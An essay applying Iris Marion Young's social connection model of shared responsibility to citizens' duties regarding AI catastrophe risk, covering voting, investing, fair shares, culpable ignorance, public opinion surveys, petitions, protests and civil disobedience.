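People usually assign responsibility by looking for someone who caused the harm voluntarily and knew enough about what they were doing. Young calls this the liability model. She wanted to keep it for thugs who beat workers and the managers who hire them, but thought it was of little use for judging shoppers who buy what those workers make. She therefore added a social connection model, in which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame.

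| | Liability model | Social connection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular wrongdoers, which tends to clear everyone else | Everyone who contributes, even if a court punishes someone |
| What is wrong | A departure from normal behaviour | Possibly the normal behaviour itself |
| Time | Mostly the past | Mostly the future |
| Each person's part | Investigators can trace it | Nobody can separate it from the rest |
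| What settles the matter | Punishment or compensation | Joining with others to change the process |

Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame. People who feel accused tend to make excuses or accuse someone else, and a long supply chain always includes others they can accuse. Under her model, even the victims have some responsibility for changing their conditions, since workers know those conditions best and have the strongest interest in improving them. They may need support from people far away to organise safely.

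### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

People who share a duty don't all have to do the same amount. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, Young proposed four measures, which Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, describes as aids to judgement, not a formula:

- Power is how far someone can influence the process.
- Privilege is how much they benefit from it.
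- Interest is how much they stand to gain from changing it.
- Collective ability is how easily they can act with others, for example through a union or a campaign group that already exists.

Applied to AI, they give roughly these results:

| | Power | Privilege | Interest | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter in a country with frontier developers | Small alone, but her representatives can bind developers | Some, through jobs and taxes | High | High |
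| Paying user | Very small | A useful tool | High | Moderate, if a boycott exists |
| Saver whose pension fund holds AI shares | Small, but the fund has votes | Gains when shares rise | High | Moderate, through the fund |
| Citizen of a country with no say | Almost none | Little | High | Low |

Interest distinguishes these four people less than it does the people in Young's example. A sweatshop worker has far more to gain from reform than a shopper, but all four would die in an AI catastrophe that killed everyone.

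Voters probably have the most demanding duty, because parties and campaign groups already exist to help them reach lawmakers. A single user can do little, but companies notice when many customers leave at once. In late February 2026, after OpenAI signed a contract with the US Defense Department, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by TechCrunch. Within days, OpenAI amended the contract to add limits on domestic surveillance. Employees and journalists had also objected, so the amendment can't be attributed to users alone.

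The saver may not know that she owns AI shares, especially if her fund tracks an index. Selling them achieves little, because someone else buys them. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan, 1999) found that the boycott of companies active in apartheid South Africa had no clear effect on share prices. Voting the shares can do more. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board because much larger funds voted with it. That wouldn't work at Alphabet or Meta, whose founders control most of the votes, or at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders choose the directors. It might work at Microsoft or Amazon. The saver can ask how her fund votes. Its managers have more power than she does, so by Young's measures they also have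 a greater duty.

The citizen with no say might be a shopkeeper in Malawi who has read about the risk but never used a chatbot. If he contributes nothing to the process, Young's model gives him no duty to change it. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* disputes this, arguing that contributing to a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for a duty to change it. For example, people who neither buy sex from children nor profit from the trade may still have a responsibility to challenge it. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown argues that responsibility for justice includes taking part in global civil society, such as cross-border campaigns. The shopkeeper could join one, or ask his government to support a treaty. But he can't do much, and his claim against the people who put him at risk without asking him is stronger than any duty he has to act.

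### A disaster that hasn't happened

Young wrote about injustices that people were already suffering, and other philosophers have applied her work to similar problems with AI. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use her model to argue that making AI fair is a job for many people besides software engineers. Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, adds that people share a responsibility to examine the norms that guide how others develop and use it. Young's model is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe may never happen.

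Young's definition allows for this, since it requires only a systematic threat. Her main example in the book is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat, can't afford another within reach of her job and faces homelessness. Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli (2013) explain in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* that Young asks whether anyone should be in such a vulnerable position. By the same reasoning, people may already suffer an injustice if a few companies expose them to a serious danger for profit and give them no say, even if the danger passes.

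However, many people in Sandy's position do lose their homes, so nobody doubts that the threat is real. Experts disagree widely about the risk from AI, and if it is tiny, or worth taking for the benefits, there may be no injustice to correct. The causes of the danger from AI are also easier to trace. A handful of companies decide which frontier models to train, so the liability model can account for more of the responsibility than it could in the clothing trade. Barry and Ferracioli think Young underestimates the liability model even in Sandy's case, because they blame politicians for bad choices about housing.

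Young's emphasis on the future suits AI particularly well, because blame and compensation would come too late after an extinction.

### Blame for doing nothing

Young thought that people who neglect their share of the work deserve criticism but not blame. According to a review of *Responsibility for Justice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she left people some freedom to decide how much they could do, but allowed others to criticise them for doing too little or acting ineffectively.

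The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to this in her foreword to the book. She wrote that if a woman has a duty to act and doesn't, then "when the relevant time passes, she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility". If nobody could be guilty of neglecting a duty, it would seem optional.

Barry and Ferracioli ask whether Young would excuse people for having done nothing for twenty years. Excusing them would give them little reason to start now and would be unfair to those who had acted. A country could waste its money, say it was too poor to help and leave more careful countries to pay for better working conditions.

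Guljar replies that people can hold one another to account through publicity and political pressure, whether or not anyone feels guilty, and that organised groups can press people who refuse to help. He also cites June Tangney and Ronda Dearing's *Shame and Guilt* (2002) as evidence that both emotions often make people defensive, but Tangney and Dearing found this mainly for shame. Guilt about a particular act more often led people to apologise and put things right, which supports Nussbaum. Blame can also bring people together. Barry and Ferracioli point out that campaigners against sweatshops mobilised ordinary shoppers partly by blaming companies such as Nike.

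Young could accept Nussbaum's objection and keep most of her theory. A voter isn't to blame for a race between companies that she did nothing to start. But if she learns that the race is dangerous, could easily help to slow it and never does, she may be to blame for neglecting to help, which is a much smaller fault than causing a disaster.

### When other people do nothing

A duty to change every unjust process would leave no time for anything else. Young admits that most people take part in many such processes and that working on all of them is too much to ask. The problem gets worse if most people ignore the duty, because those who accept it then have more to do.

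The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that doing good is a shared project, and that it can't require anyone to sacrifice more than they would have to if everyone did their part. Suppose that passing a good AI law takes 100 million hours of campaigning, and 50 million citizens can help. Each citizen's fair share is two hours. If only a million help, each would have to give 100 hours to get the law passed, but under Murphy's principle each still owes only two.

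Critics object to Murphy's principle with an example in which you and a stranger see two children drowning, and each of you could easily save one. You save one child, but the stranger walks away. The principle seems to let you leave the other child to drown because you have done your share, and almost nobody accepts that conclusion.

Murphy's limit is easier to defend in politics. Wading in again would certainly save the second child, whereas another 98 hours of letters to legislators might achieve nothing. But fair shares alone wouldn't pass the law either, since a million people giving two hours each would supply only 2% of the effort needed. Someone with two hours to give should probably spend them persuading others to join in, which is also their responsibility under Young's model. The limit also excuses powerful people from less, since a senator's fair share is much more than two hours.

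### Not knowing

Nobody can act on a danger they have never heard of, so ignorance is often a good excuse, but not if the person should have known better. Holly Smith's paper *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He doesn't know that the treatment is dangerous because he didn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. He is to blame for not reading it, but philosophers disagree about whether he is also to blame for the blindness.

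Citizens aren't obliged to keep up with AI research the way doctors must keep up with medical research. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that many voters have good reason to stay uninformed, because learning about politics takes time and one vote is very unlikely to change the result. A nurse who works nights and has never heard of recursive self-improvement has done nothing wrong. A legislator who votes on an AI bill without reading a summary has no such excuse, and neither does a fund manager who buys Anthropic's shares without looking at the risks in its prospectus.

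Some people have heard the warnings about AI and would prefer not to think about them. When the head of an AI company says publicly that the industry is moving too fast, a paying customer can't easily claim that she had no reason to wonder. She doesn't have to agree with him. An hour's reading might convince her that the sceptics are right, and she would then have better grounds than convenience for her belief.

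### Harms that are certain

Some people think citizens should deal with present suffering before worrying about a disaster that may never come. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that around $5,000 spent on preventing malaria saves a life. Researchers have tested bed nets in large trials, but they can't run a trial of a campaign to slow AI.

Suppose a donor can give $5,000 either to an AI campaign or to a charity that distributes malaria nets. If her gift to the campaign would have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing the deaths of all 8 billion people, it would save eight lives in expectation, and the campaign looks better than the nets. If the chance is one in 100 billion, it would save only 0.08 lives in expectation, and the nets are far better. She can't tell which chance is right, so it would be reasonable for her to choose the nets.

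This argument applies better to donating money than to voting or writing to a representative, which take little effort and don't take nets away from anyone. Some policies also help with both kinds of harm. Rules that make companies report incidents and submit to outside tests could expose models that help criminals commit fraud today as well as models that might escape control later.

### One vote

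A single vote changes an election only if the result would otherwise be a tie or a one-vote defeat. *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin, 2012) uses polls taken before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance of this happening. It was about 1 in 60 million for the average voter and 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote counted most, such as New Mexico and Virginia.

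A single vote is more likely to decide a smaller election. Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter (2003) examined nearly a century of American election results in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*. Roughly one in 100,000 votes for Congress, and one in 15,000 for state legislatures, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. So far, all binding American laws on frontier AI have come from states.

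A vote can still be worth casting at these odds. Suppose one presidential candidate's policies would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points compared with the other's. Electing that candidate saves 8 million lives in expectation, so the average vote, with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, saves about 0.13 lives. If the voter is only 60% sure which candidate is safer, and a wrong choice would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the figure falls to about 0.03. That is a lot for an hour's effort, but the 0.1 points are invented, and the calculation gives no reason to vote to someone who can't tell which candidate is safer on AI.

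Organising helps because people can influence others and tell politicians what they want. A vote for a candidate doesn't show whether the voter cared about AI, taxes or abortion, but fifty phone calls about one bill show which issue the callers care about. Adding votes together doesn't make each vote worth more, because a group of 1,000 voters has about 1,000 times one voter's chance of deciding an election.

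There is good evidence that citizens can sway both legislators and elections. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, which made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Andreas Madestam and colleagues, 2013) compared places where it rained during the conservative Tea Party's protests of April 2009 with places that stayed dry. Dry weather brought out more protesters, and each additional protester led to well over one extra Republican vote the next year. Legislators hear more opposition on AI than on bullying, though, because citizens have to compete with well-funded lobbyists.

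### What the public wants

Surveys find strong support for regulating AI, even at the cost of speed:

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
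| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should developers build superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, published March 2025 | 3,513 UK adults | How important is it that government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm? | 88% said important |

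The wording probably raised some of these figures. Few people will tell an interviewer they oppose safety, and none of the questions mentioned China or delayed medical treatments. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns against building superintelligence. But Gallup did ask people to choose between rules and speed, and the result wasn't close. All three surveys took place before the incidents of summer 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

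People can support a rule without letting it decide their vote. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In 2025 they mostly named problems such as the government, immigration and the cost of living, and hardly anyone named technology of any kind. Dissatisfaction with AI seems to have mattered more in the November 2026 elections. But a politician who expects people to vote based on prices can ignore what 80% of them think about AI without losing many votes.

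### Petitions, protests and local campaigns

Petitions have worked best when they reached someone with the legal power to act. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. Charities, former employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. The next May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (2025) that it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. More than 100,000 people have signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it is safe, but no government has adopted the ban.

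A protest can also win support from more powerful people. In June 2025 the campaign group PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information it had promised. Two months later 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that made much the same complaint. Google said it had kept its commitments, and Parliament passed no law as a result.

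Local campaigns against data centres have had larger measurable effects. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that developers abandoned and $46 billion that they delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Most residents objected to noise, water use or higher electricity bills rather than superintelligence. Developers can also move. After Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, its developer pursued the project outside the city limits. Young noticed the same problem with sweatshops, where two new factories were likely to open for each one that closed. Local campaigns can make AI slower and more expensive to build, but only a law that covers a wider area can stop developers from going elsewhere.

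### Breaking the law

Members of the group Stop AI have gone further, repeatedly blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office in 2024 and 2025. Police arrested several of them. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage at a public event to serve Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify at their trial. The group said the trial would let a jury hear about the risk of extinction.

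Its argument resembles the legal defence of necessity, which excuses someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm, such as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. American judges seldom let protesters use it. They usually require the harm to be imminent and the defendant to have had no reasonable legal alternative. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that people who break one law to protest against a different law or policy can never use the defence. State courts can decide differently, and in 2019 a Washington appeals court ruled that a climate protester who had closed a valve on an oil pipeline should have been allowed to present the defence to a jury.

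An act can be illegal and still be morally justified. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that civil disobedience should be public and non-violent, that protesters should accept the legal consequences, and that they should normally try lawful methods first. Blocking a door in daylight and waiting for the police meets the first three conditions. The fourth condition is harder to meet when voters have just elected a Congress whose leaders promise to regulate AI, unless the protesters can show that the danger will arrive before a law takes effect.
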